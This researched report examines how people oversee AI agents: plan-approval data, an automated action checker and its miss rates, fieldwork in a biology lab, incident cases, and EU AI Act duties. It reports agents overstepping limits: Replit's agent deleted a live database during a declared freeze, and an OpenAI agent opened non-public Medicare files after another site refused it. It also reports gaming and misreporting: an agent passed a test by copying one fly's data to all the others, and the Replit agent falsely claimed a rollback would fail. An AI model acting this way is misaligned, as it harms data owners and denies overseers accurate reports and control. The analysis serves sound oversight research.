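A plan is closer to what the user cares about than most commands are. In the same 400,000 sessions, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the work. The survey in *From Delegation to Action Approval* found a similar pattern. Only 34% of developers gave agents a high degree of independence in planning, the lowest share for any of eleven activities, compared with 53% in testing. People may reject plans because they have opinions about them but not about most commands. If so, their reasons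 for rejecting a plan should mostly concern the goal or the approach, and they should reject more plans after vague requests than after detailed ones.

A rejection may also mean only "not yet". In plan mode the user can send the agent back to keep planning, and Anthropic doesn't say whether it counts this as a rejection. Suppose it does, and suppose that 100 users all end up approving a plan after rejecting 64 drafts between them. They have then seen 164 drafts and rejected

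$$\frac{64}{164} \approx 39\%,$$

although nobody abandoned a task. To find out, Anthropic would have to follow each rejected draft to its next version and count the tasks that never reached an approved plan.

Revision and closeness to the goal seem the most likely explanations, because people object about as often to finished stretches of work. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) analysed almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of turns, where a turn is the agent's work between one user message and the next. Language models assigned these labels, and the developers were early adopters, so the similarity to the 39% for plans may be partly a coincidence. Still, rejecting a plan may often be ordinary steering, done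 before the work instead of after it.

To separate the explanations, a researcher would need to know what was on the screen for each plan and request, how many had come before, how long the user took to answer, and what the user did next. Some companies could begin collecting this themselves. According to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (2026), Codex can export users' messages and approval decisions to a company's own logs. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, though, only 20% of developers said they logged or audited agents' actions.

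### How oversight changes with experience

Users give Claude Code more freedom as they get used to it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and that this share rose above 40% by 750 sessions. Users also interrupted more often with experience, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% among those with about 10 sessions. Anthropic concludes that experienced users may be approving less in advance and stepping in more often when something goes wrong, rather than necessarily giving up oversight. In Baum and Laux's terms, this would be a move from being in the loop to being on the loop.

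The users with 750 sessions may differ from newcomers in more than experience. The figures on automatic approval cover only accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when the study appeared had averaged about five sessions a day. People who use an agent that heavily may have been more willing to delegate from the start.

More interruptions don't necessarily prevent more harm. Users most often interrupted to supply missing context or a correction (32%) or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Stopping a dangerous action isn't among the five common reasons Anthropic lists. Someone on the loop also has to be watching at the right moment. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and a command that deletes a database can finish in less than a second. The 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between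 October 2025 and January 2026, and few people will watch a screen for that long.

The study also covers agents that Anthropic's customers built on its models. Claude classified nearly a million of their actions and judged that a person was involved in some way in 73% of them. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks but 67% for complex ones, where a mistake is presumably harder to notice. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, but that is still about 8,000. "Involved" covers much more than approving an action. Claude also had little context, and some customers may have had a later review that it couldn't detect.

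### Figures from outside Anthropic

No other company appears to have published how often its users approve actions or reject plans. OpenAI comes closest, with an illustrative sample in Trębacz and colleagues of 10,000 Codex actions by the company's own staff. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox, and the other 720 would have interrupted the user in manual mode. The checker approved 713 of the 720 and refused seven. After the refusals, the agent found a safer way to continue in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three. Because a checker made these decisions, they don't provide a second measurement of people to compare with the 97%. Trębacz and colleagues also found a "sizable minority" of users who allowed every command beginning with "python", much as in Claude Code, but they give no percentage.

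Independent research by Baumann and colleagues found that users interrupted Claude Code in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote, while the agent stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3%. Anthropic had found instead that the agent asked more often than people interrupted. The two studies cover different users and mostly different months. Anthropic may also count more kinds of stop as a request for clarification. Of the stops it recorded, 35% were to offer a choice between approaches, which plan mode could encourage. Whichever result is closer for most users, someone who relies on the agent to ask when it is unsure will often not be asked.

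Developers' complaints suggest what a plan review could catch. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, used a language model to search 20,574 sessions for episodes in which a developer objected, and found 16,118. The agent had broken an explicit constraint in 38% of these episodes and misread what the developer wanted in 27%, though one episode could fall into several categories. A plan gives the user a chance to notice a misreading before the work starts. It helps less with broken constraints, because the agent can include a constraint in its plan and then ignore it.

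About 90% of the episodes created extra work or reduced trust but did no irreversible damage. That estimate is rough, since the model that graded severity matched human experts only 64% of the time. More than a quarter of the sessions come from an earlier release of SWE-chat, so the two studies aren't fully independent. Tang and colleagues count only objections that developers typed, so they miss episodes where someone quietly undid a change or approved a fault without ever noticing it.

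### An automated checker as the default

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans, unless the user or an administrator had set a different default. Enterprise customers still had to switch it on. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that most Claude apps would get the same default the following week on the same three plans. In *Running auto mode in production*, an article on Anthropic's product blog, Vorwerck (2026) reports that Claude Code works nine times as long between interruptions as it did under the old default.

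The automated checker stands in for the designer, who can't see the plan but can write rules in advance. When the agent proposes an action that could do damage, the checker compares it with the kinds of action that Anthropic has prohibited, then with a list of exceptions, and finally with what the user asked for. It treats anything the agent chose by itself as unauthorised until the user approves it. In one case at Anthropic, someone asked for read-only access to billing data, and the checker stopped the agent when it tried to assign a role with full control over the account.

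So the checker uses the request only to decide whether the request covers each action. It doesn't check whether the actions together will achieve what the user wanted. Suppose a manager asks for a report on last quarter's sales, and the agent uses a table that doesn't subtract returned goods. Reading the file, adding up the numbers and saving the document in the project folder are each harmless, but the report is wrong. If the plan had included "use the gross sales table", the manager might have caught the mistake.

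Anthropic's tests of the original version show a similar limit. The checker wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 actions from employees' real work. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker identified the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to.

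The number of times a checker refuses is no easier to interpret than a person's approval rate. At the software company Gusto, about 10% of sessions included a refusal, which Vorwerck presents as evidence that the checker is doing real work. A typical Claude Code session has about four turns of ten actions. If the checker wrongly blocked 0.4% of those 40 actions, independently of one another, the share of sessions with at least one false alarm would be

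$$1 - 0.996^{40} \approx 15\%.$$

This is a rough estimate, because many actions never reach the checker and Gusto's sessions may not be typical. But it means false alarms alone could account for the 10%.

### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared the harm in real sessions. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded each session on two scales from 0 to 10. The first measured severity, with 0 for overwriting a scratch file, 7 for deleting rows from a production database (one that a live service depends on), and 10 for irreversible harm to a whole company. The second measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

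Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a harmful action of severity 7 or more that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The rate was higher with manual approval at every severity level Anthropic tested.

Auto mode was still optional at that time, so users chose which group they were in. Some engineers deliberately return to manual approval when they work on production systems, where an action is most likely to reach severity 7. Suppose serious harm occurs in 10% of flagged sessions on production systems and 1% of all others, in either mode. If 59% of the manual sessions but only 16% of the auto-mode sessions involved production systems, the overall rates would be 6.3% for manual approval and 2.4% for auto mode, even though the checker made no difference.

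The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged auto-mode sessions more than about 2.6 times as often as manual ones, serious harm would be more common in auto mode across all sessions. Anthropic doesn't report how often the systems flagged either kind of session. On the other hand, the agent may do more in each auto-mode session because it pauses less. That would give it more chances to cause harm and make the lower rate more impressive.

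Under "manual approval", some harmful commands may have run without a person reading them, because about half of command-line users had standing rules that allowed some shell commands without a request. Auto mode suspends the broadest of these rules, so part of its advantage could come from switching off permissions that users should never have granted rather than from better judgement about single actions.

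The change of default in August allows a fairer comparison. Anthropic could measure harm across all sessions, in any mode, from accounts that had never set a default, before and after 14 August. It could then check whether something else had changed in the same weeks by looking at enterprise accounts, which at first stayed on the old default.

### Work that people still check by hand

Anthropic calls switching to auto mode "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action manually, and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, 76.6% of practitioners said they already check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully than others.

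In Vorwerck's article, engineers explain when they leave auto mode to check the agent's work themselves. They are customers that Anthropic chose to feature, so they aren't evidence of what is usual. Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at Gusto, leaves auto mode when he works on production infrastructure and verifies each of the agent's actions. Kai Zhou of the self-driving company Nuro uses auto mode for all his own code, but when the agent reviews a colleague's code on his behalf, he leaves auto mode and reads each review before it goes out.

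Leaving auto mode replaces the checker with a person, but Evan Magnussen, who manages platform engineering at the health-technology company Garner Health, uses both. He keeps the checker on but has configured it not to approve actions that contact other people, so an email to a colleague can't go out on the checker's approval alone.

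## What fieldwork and incidents show about absent designers

The engineers in Vorwerck's article go back to checking manually when they know a system is live or a message will reach a colleague. Anthropic doesn't have that information, and the engineers don't know how the agent has failed for thousands of other customers. Fieldwork and incident reports cover only a few cases, but in enough detail to work out who had the information that could have prevented a failure.

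### Who knows what

| Party | Knows | Can change | Failures it can recognise alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designer | How the agent tends to fail across many users and tasks | The model, the default settings and the built-in limits | A mistake that recurs across customers, or an action almost no user would want |
| Deployer | Which systems and data the agent can reach, and who else depends on them | Permissions, the choice of reviewer and the time available for review | Access that the job doesn't require, or a reviewer who has no time to review |
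| User | The goal and what a good result looks like | The request, the plan if the product shows it, and what happens to the result | A misread goal, once it is visible in the plan or the result |

Some failures can't be foreseen from what the designer, the deployer or the user knows alone. In the branch deletion, the designer could know that the agent tends to write patterns that match too much, the deployer that several teams keep work on the same server, and the user which branches count as old. Each of them could review the pattern and find nothing wrong with it. Someone would have to combine at least two of these facts to see that the pattern would delete a colleague's unfinished work.

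Someone can also hold a role without the knowledge that usually goes with it. A user who installs an agent on a laptop becomes its deployer, but may not know which storage the agent can reach.

### A laboratory that tests agents

Passi and Singh did fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory where biologists and computer scientists test agents such as Claude Code and Codex. The team turns ordinary research work into repeatable tasks, such as running an analysis or drawing a plot, and asks whether an agent can complete them in a way scientists would accept. The team sets the conditions, lets the agent run without anyone watching it continuously, and then studies the outputs, traces and logs. Passi and Singh took notes at the team's meetings and interviewed people who build, use and study agents.

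One of their cases is the fruit-fly analysis described earlier, in which the agent used a single fly to represent the group and still passed the test. The agent had picked a fly with plenty of labelled data and in effect copied that fly's values to all the others. Ryo (a pseudonym), the lead researcher, called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong".

The shortcut loses the variation between flies. Suppose five flies speed up by 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 millimetres per second when the light comes on, an average of 4. An agent that copies the middle fly's result five times also reports an average of 4 and passes the test. But the real responses range from nothing to twice the average, while the agent's are all identical. A biologist who relied on the agent's data would be far too confident about the effect of the light.

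The team recognised the error because its members already knew the correct method. A plan might have revealed the shortcut earlier, but only if the agent had already chosen the fly when it wrote the plan and had mentioned it there.

In another task, the agent had to label each moment of a fly's leg movement as stance (leg on the ground) or swing (leg in the air). Tracking software records the position of the leg tip in each video frame. The agent had to turn these positions into speeds, smooth out the noise, and apply a cutoff, such as 20 millimetres per second, below which the leg counts as on the ground. It also needed a second file that records when the fly is walking, because the labels make no sense while the fly is grooming.

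Ryo starts by checking the data with a plot of the fly's two front legs. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so one line should rise as the other falls. If it doesn't, something has already gone wrong. He can read the plot in a few seconds without following everything the agent did.

This check can miss a smaller error. Python numbers items from zero, while MATLAB, another programming language common in laboratories, numbers them from one. An agent that moves data between them without adjusting the numbering shifts every label by one frame. The program runs without an error message and the curves still look plausible, but the label is wrong wherever stance changes to swing or back. If a fly takes ten steps a second and the camera records 100 frames a second (again, invented numbers), there are 20 such changes a second, so 20 of every 100 labels are wrong.

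Every line of a plan for this task could be correct, including "Match the walking periods to the speed data", because the error is in how the agent carries out that step. The designer is best placed to know that agents confuse the two ways of counting, and the biologist to know that a shift of one frame matters.

Passi and Singh also followed a debate about how much of the method to include in the agent's instructions. Rachel, who supervised the project, worried that very detailed instructions could "smuggle a solution" into the test. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with minimal instructions, but it cost more to run with detailed ones because it processed more text.

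Passi and Singh had other fieldwork sites, but the cases they describe in detail all come from this laboratory. Cases from a single laboratory can establish that a kind of failure occurs and how people noticed it, but not how often it occurs. This team was also looking for failures, knew the right answers, and examined finished runs with no result waiting to be published. A scientist with a deadline would probably find the same errors harder to catch. On the other hand, Passi and Singh chose cases that illustrate their argument, and their notes on the proxy fly date from October 2025, so newer agents may make these particular mistakes less often.

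### Four conditions for oversight

Passi and Singh argue that a person can oversee an agent effectively only with knowledge, observation, control and intervention. Knowledge means a realistic understanding of what the agent can do and how it fails. Observation means being able to see and interpret its steps and assumptions as well as its result. Control means being able to direct the agent, for example by limiting its tools or forbidding a course of action. Intervention means stopping the agent, redirecting it or undoing its work in time.

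Intervention depends on the other three, because a person who can't tell that something is wrong won't know when to press a stop button. Passi and Singh found that designers of the products they examined put most of their effort into intervention and sometimes control. They suggest this is because adding a confirmation prompt is easier than producing a usable account of what an agent has done.

A complete record isn't enough to let a reviewer observe what agents do. Passi and Singh cite a test in which Magentic-One, a team of five agents, had to find the westernmost and easternmost US cities where presidents were born. The agents exchanged 90 messages totalling 7,230 words. At 240 words a minute, a reviewer would need half an hour to read them, perhaps longer than it would take to work out the answer by hand.

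The experiments with reviewers fit this framework fairly well. He and colleagues gave people control by letting them edit plans, but few knew enough about the software to repair the faulty currency transaction. The redesigned Magentic-UI display was meant to improve observation, but reviewers caught no more errors with it. Meeting one condition therefore doesn't make up for missing another. The framework sets no threshold for "adequate" knowledge or "sufficient" observation, so an organisation can't use it to certify its reviewers and would still have to measure how many faults they catch.

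### A deleted database

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was using Replit's coding agent to build an app for SaaStr, the community for software businesses that he founded. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted the live database, which contained data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Replit designed the agent and hosted the app. Lemkin was the deployer, user and reviewer.

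Lemkin had declared a freeze, during which Replit's agent wasn't supposed to change anything. According to SaaStr, he warned the agent eleven times in capital letters. SFist (2025) reports that the agent had also disregarded an instruction to "always show all proposed changes before implementing". Lemkin had in effect asked for a plan review, but his instruction was only text in a conversation. Replit didn't yet offer a planning mode in which the software would have blocked changes.

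A plan written at the start would probably not have mentioned the deletion. According to SaaStr, the agent ran the destructive commands after its database queries came back empty, so it was reacting to something it found along the way. This account relies at least partly on the agent's own explanation, in which it claimed to have "panicked". Passi and Singh warn that explanations a model produces after the fact are often inaccurate or incomplete, so a log of the commands would be better evidence.

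If the software had stopped the agent just before the deletion and asked Lemkin, his decision would have been easy, because the freeze meant he should refuse every request. On an ordinary day, he might have approved a request to reset the development database, which programmers use for testing. SaaStr's team had assumed that this was separate from the live database, but Replit used a single database for both. The request would have looked harmless to Lemkin, who knew the goal best. Replit's engineers knew how the storage worked, but had no reason to know that this customer had declared a freeze.

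Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, wrote that the deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible". He offered Lemkin a refund and promised a postmortem to determine exactly what had happened, as NDTV reported. Replit also made several changes to the product:

- It separated development databases from live ones. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* reported that this was already in beta testing later that month. According to SaaStr, the agent is restricted to the development side by default.
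- It extended its restore function to cover the state of the database, and gave the agent access to Replit's documentation on recovering data.
- It introduced Plan mode, which Sawers (2025) described as recent on 1 October. The user reviews a list of tasks and approves it by selecting "Start building", as Replit explains in its documentation. The mode is optional, and Replit's *Plan vs. Build Mode* notes that the agent builds directly when the user switches it off.

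Separating the databases would most clearly have prevented the loss. It works even if the user reads nothing, the agent departs from its plan, or the user misunderstands how the storage works. Replit could also do it for every customer without seeing any plans. Plan mode would have protected Lemkin only while he stayed in it. SaaStr welcomed it as a way to keep discussing ideas during a freeze, but doubted it would truly enforce one.

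After the deletion, the agent wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback, which restores an earlier version, wouldn't work, but he recovered the data himself. He later told Fortune that he would now challenge such a statement. To do that, a user needs a source of information about the system other than the agent.

### An agent whose designer was also its user

OpenAI had much better access to its agent in June 2026 than most designers have. It was running the agent internally for its own training or evaluation. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, lists OpenAI as both developer and deployer. No outside customer had set the task, so OpenAI was in effect the user too.

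The agent's task was to research medical spending in Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on documents released through the Australian parliament. On 19 June, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then opened non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance programme.

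OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, 54 days later, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". OpenAI notified Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, another 29 days later, on 10 September. It emailed an inbox for tips from the public, where staff noticed the message about a day and a half later.

OpenAI said its models "took actions we did not intend" and that it had found no evidence of access to patient records, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal* reported that Australia's deputy prime minister said the portal held aggregated statistics. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised the late notice and said investigators would also examine why the government's systems had missed the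 breach.

The number of runs explains the designer's absence here better than several common reasons, which don't apply. OpenAI didn't have to guess what a customer wanted, and no customer's firewall hid the run. But at two minutes each, reading just one billion runs would take about 33 million hours. Random sampling wouldn't have helped much. A team that read one run in 100,000 would have read 10,000 runs out of every billion and still had only a 0.001% chance of picking this one.

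Reading the plan beforehand would probably not have revealed the problem. "Look for spending figures on government websites" is a sensible way to research medical spending, and the agent turned to the Medicare portal only after another site had refused it. But designers don't need to read every run to respond to a refusal. Software could stop an agent that a website has refused, or limit it from the start to approved sites, and either rule would apply to all the runs. OpenAI knew more about this agent than anyone else did, but Information Age reports that the company was running it without the usual safeguards of its public models.

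The case shows that a designer running its own agent can be just as absent as one that is a separate company from the user, if nobody is watching the run. Scale explains the absence for only the first 54 days. For the next 29 days, OpenAI's security team knew about the incident but the Australian agency didn't, because nobody passed the information on.

### Who takes the blame

Passi and Singh use the term "moral crumple zone", from a 2019 paper by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's metaphor, the person nearest to an automated system absorbs the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the system and the organisations behind it.

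Passi and Singh see a risk of this in how companies present agents. When OpenAI announced an agent mode for ChatGPT in 2025, it assured users that "you're always in control". If users believe that, and an agent then does damage with their approval, it is easy to conclude that the users are at fault.

The Replit case fits the term only if Lemkin couldn't have prevented the failure and took the blame anyway. He could do little to prevent the deletion. He had prohibited changes but couldn't enforce the prohibition, and he didn't know that his tests ran on live data. But he did choose to put real data into a tool he was still trying out.

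Most of the blame went to Replit. Masad publicly accepted that the deletion should have been impossible, offered a refund and changed the product. The Stack also criticized Lemkin, suggesting that he may have accepted the agent's claim about the rollback because he hadn't read the manual. But that criticism was about the recovery, which he had more control over than the deletion.

Lemkin was therefore in the position Elish describes, but he mostly escaped the consequences. Being a paying customer who reported the failure publicly as it happened may have helped him. An employee who approves a bad action inside a company is in a weaker position, especially if the log contains little besides their name and the word "approved". The term doesn't fit the Medicare case, because nobody was reviewing the run and no one nearby could be blamed.

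### Dividing the work of oversight

Passi and Singh recommend that builders, their word for designers, let users click on part of a result to see the steps behind it. They also recommend that builders explain what each setting does and adapt the amount of detail to the reader. An expert on a high-stakes task may need the full trace, while a beginner may do better with alerts and short summaries.

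Deployers should obtain access to logs and the right to an independent assessment before they adopt an agent. They should decide in advance what counts as an incident, and include cases like the proxy fly, where the method was wrong even though nobody broke into anything. They should specify who can stop an agent or withdraw its access, and give these people training and paid time for the work.

The staff time needed for review is probably the largest burden. If 50 employees each spend half an hour a day reviewing agents, that takes 25 hours a day, or about three full-time jobs. Keeping detailed logs for an independent assessor also means keeping copies of confidential material that the agent has read. The recommendations for deployers assume an organisation with some bargaining power, and a single customer such as Lemkin can hardly negotiate audit rights with Replit. Where one company is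 both designer and deployer, as OpenAI was, dividing duties between the two roles doesn't add an independent reviewer, so someone outside the company would have to provide that check.

### Keeping reviewers able to review

Mitchell and colleagues argue that reviewing agents can make people worse at reviewing. They build on an "irony of automation" that Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a system does by itself, the less practice its operator gets, so the operator is least prepared to take over when it matters most. A programmer who has spent two years approving an agent's code may have written little code in that time, and a newcomer may never acquire the skill.

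They also describe a possible effect on the agents. If designers train agents to produce plans that users approve, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, the training rewards plans that are easy to skim. This can happen without the agent intending to deceive anyone, as long as users' approval doesn't reliably reflect a plan's quality.

The evidence that reviewers lose skill is suggestive but mostly indirect. Mitchell and colleagues draw on research into other kinds of automation, early findings of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, and developers' accounts of their own declining attention. None of this research measures how often the same reviewers catch problems before and after a year of checking agents' plans.

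They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise, which requires keeping track of a whole plan as it unfolds. That is a good reason to expect people to adapt more slowly, but not to rule out that they will. Anthropic's finding that experienced users interrupt Claude Code more often than beginners could be an early sign of adaptation.

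The paper proposes remedies for both designers and deployers. Designers could have users record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation, or ask them what they are assuming when they approve a risky step. They could also group related actions for review and have software check whatever doesn't require judgement. Deployers could schedule breaks, rotate reviewers, and plant known errors to see whether anyone catches them. They could also have people regularly do the work without an agent.

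The cost of that last proposal grows with the usefulness of the agent. Suppose an agent makes someone $k$ times as productive, and the employer sets aside a share $s$ of working time for unassisted practice. The share of output lost is

$$s\left(1 - \frac{1}{k}\right).$$

Setting aside one day in ten for work without the agent reduces output by 5% if the agent doubles productivity and by 8% if it multiplies productivity by five. An employer might accept that loss for a surgeon or a pilot but be tempted to cut the day for an office worker, even though the office worker's skill may be the only check on the agent.

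Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that measuring reviewers' behaviour is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the data to judge performance. The measurements also become less reliable once people are rewarded for scoring well on them, an effect known as Goodhart's law. If a company requires at least two minutes per review, people can leave the window open for two minutes and read something else. Planted errors are harder to game, but they take up reviewers' time.

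Another proposal is to keep the reviewer separate from anyone who benefits when the work goes ahead. A hospital or a bank could do this, but it is harder in consumer products, where users usually review their own tasks. A second reviewer would have less interest in approving the plan, but would also know less about what the user wanted.

Passi wrote both papers, with different colleagues, so their agreement isn't independent support. He is also a contracted researcher at Microsoft, as Data & Society (2026) discloses. Mitchell and colleagues present their inventory as a starting point and call for research to evaluate the proposals. Of the experiments described earlier, the one by Ghosh and colleagues comes closest to testing what an approval assumes.

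### The case for fewer interruptions

Mitchell and colleagues concede that users may dislike systems designed to make them rely less on AI. Users can have good reasons for this. They know what they are trying to achieve, how much harm a mistake would do, and what else they could do with the time. A designer who adds a stop for everyone applies one estimate of the harm and the lost time to people whose situations differ widely. Passi and Singh agree in part, saying that an agent loses much of its value if its user has to review every action.

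Replit's later choices suggest that demand for independent agents remained strong. In September 2025, two months after the deletion, Replit (2025) introduced four levels of autonomy for its agent. They range from only carrying out a list of tasks to "completely autonomous planning" at the highest level, called Max. Replit thus let customers supervise less at about the same time as it added a mode for reviewing plans.

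The argument is strongest when users risk only their own work and can easily restore it. Someone building a private website for fun may reasonably prefer an occasional broken page to twenty questions an hour. The argument is weaker when users don't understand the risk. Lemkin knew his goal better than Replit did, but he didn't know that a test could reach his live data. The argument is weakest when the loss falls on other people. Neither the executives in his database nor the Australian government had chosen how closely the AI was supervised in their case.

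Safety can also improve without more interruptions. Separating Replit's databases protects customers without asking them anything, and so would a rule that stops an internal agent after a website has refused it access. Such limits leave people more time to look for mistakes that depend on the goal or the method. No permission setting would have stopped the agent that used one fly to represent the group, because it was allowed to read all the data and write the file. To catch the mistake, someone who knew how to analyse the flies had to check how the agent had calculated the average.

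## How law and guidance divide the duty to review

The scientists in the fruit-fly laboratory checked how the agent had worked because that was their research. Whether anyone else has to check depends largely on what the agent is for. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to arrange human oversight for a limited set of "high-risk" uses, such as assessing people for loans. Even for these uses, it does not generally require a person to approve an agent's plan before the agent starts. Singapore's voluntary guidance on agents comes closer by recommending human approval at certain points.

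### What the AI Act asks of designers and deployers

The Act calls the company that develops a system and puts it on the market under its own name the "provider". This is roughly the product's designer. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 14*, a provider must build a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider can build safeguards into the product, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The people who oversee the system must be in a position to:

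- understand what it can and can't do, and monitor it for malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a safe halt.

In Baum and Laux's terms, a person on the loop can do all of this. Article 14 requires people in the loop for only one use, remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a street camera with a database. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, though the law can waive this for police and border authorities. The Act doesn't require the two people to see a plan.

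Under the Commission's text of *Article 26*, a deployer must follow the provider's instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk.

These two articles can indirectly make plan review compulsory. If the provider's instructions require an employee to approve each plan, the deployer must arrange this. But the provider chooses whether to include that instruction, and the deployer remains free to organise its own staff. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, call the division of responsibility for automation bias asymmetric. The explicit duty to enable awareness of the bias falls on the provider, who can put a warning in the manual. But the deployer decides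 how much time a reviewer gets for each case, which probably matters more than a warning.

None of these duties applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, including loans. For AI in regulated products, such as safety components that need an outside assessment, the date is 2 August 2028. The postponement was partly because the technical standards were late. According to the October 2026 update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), only one standard for high-risk systems had appeared, on quality management, so providers still have no harmonised standard for what makes oversight "effective".

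A system already on the market when the rules start to apply falls under them only if its design later changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. A company could sell a loan agent in November 2027 and avoid the new duties until it significantly changed the design. Most agents change before long, but it isn't obvious whether replacing an agent's language model is a significant change of design. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) reports that the EU's AI Office is preparing guidelines on the closely related question of when a change to a high-risk system counts as a "substantial modification".

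### Why many agents fall outside the high-risk class

Annex III covers eight areas, including education, employment, law enforcement and essential services. Within each, only specific uses count as high-risk, and the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe the list as exhaustive. Writing software and buying groceries aren't on it. The classification depends on the intended use, so an agent that can delete a company's live database isn't necessarily high-risk legally. Even if the oversight rules had applied in July 2025, they probably wouldn't have covered Lemkin's use of Replit's agent.

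The same coding agent could count as high-risk if a company sold it for ranking programmers by the quality of their work, because evaluating employees is on the list of high-risk uses. General-purpose agents are harder to classify. The Commission's draft guidelines treat a system as high-risk if the provider presents it as broadly applicable and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service isn't enough if the provider's advertising promotes them. The law firm Hogan Lovells calls this "a very significant expansion" that could bring in general-purpose agents and the organisations that deploy them. The guidelines are still a draft and won't be binding even when final, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

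People who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes still have no deployer's duties under the amended AI Act, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. Someone who lets an agent book a family holiday may be the only person who reviews its plan, but the Act doesn't oblige them to read it.

### A bank that assesses loans with another company's agent

Suppose a software company sells an agent for assessing personal loans, and a bank deploys it. A loan officer gives the agent an application and receives a recommendation. This use is high-risk because the agent evaluates a person's creditworthiness. An agent intended only for loans to companies would not be in the high-risk class, even if a company's owner personally backed the loan.

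The bank can't take the agent out of the high-risk class by having an officer sign every decision, because the Commission's draft states that human involvement doesn't change what a system is for. A provider can claim an exemption for narrow or preparatory tasks, but not if the system profiles people. Assessing someone's finances to predict whether they will repay is a standard case of profiling. The bank also can't avoid the classification by using separate agents to collect documents, calculate, and write the recommendation, since the draft treats linked agents that together serve a high-risk purpose as one system.

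| Party | Before the run | During the run and afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Software company (provider) | Builds in oversight measures or specifies them for the bank; explains the agent's limits; provides a way to stop it | Monitors how the agent performs in use, partly from deployers' reports |
| Bank (deployer) | Appoints competent officers with authority and support; checks that the data it supplies are relevant and representative; informs applicants that it uses the system | Monitors the agent; keeps logs; suspends it if it presents a risk; reports serious incidents |
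| Loan officer (user and reviewer) | Learns what the agent can do and how it fails | Interprets the recommendation; overrides it or stops the agent if necessary |

The Act puts these duties on the two companies. The bank assigns the officer's duties and has to give the officer enough authority to carry them out. Because it is a financial institution, the bank can meet its duty to monitor the agent by complying with the governance rules already in financial law.

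Now suppose the applicant is a ski instructor who earns €4,000 a month from December to March and €1,000 in each of the other eight months. She applies on 1 December for a loan with repayments of €500 a month. The agent plans to use her average income over the past three months, which is €1,000, so the repayments come to 50% of her income. Over a full year she averages

$$\frac{4 \times 4{,}000 + 8 \times 1{,}000}{12} = 2{,}000 \text{ euros a month},$$

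and the repayments come to 25%. If the bank refuses anyone above 40%, the choice of period decides the case.

An officer who reviewed the plan could change "three months" to "twelve months" before the agent calculated anything. If the officer sees only "repayments are 50% of income: decline", they have to suspect an ordinary-looking number and ask where the income figure came from. Either arrangement could comply with Article 14, as long as the officer has the means to interpret the recommendation and the power to override it.

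The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives the instructor some further protection. It restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. When it allows a lender to make such a decision, the applicant can generally demand that a person intervene. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if the lender relies on it heavily. But the right to have a person look at a refusal doesn't require anyone to check the plan that led to it.

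### When the bank becomes the provider

The division changes if the bank buys a general office agent and configures it to assess loans. Under the Commission's text of *Article 25*, a deployer becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose, substantially modifies a high-risk system, or puts its own name on one. In the last case, a contract can allocate the duties differently. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system?* (2026) gives the example of an organisation that creates an agent to sift job applications.

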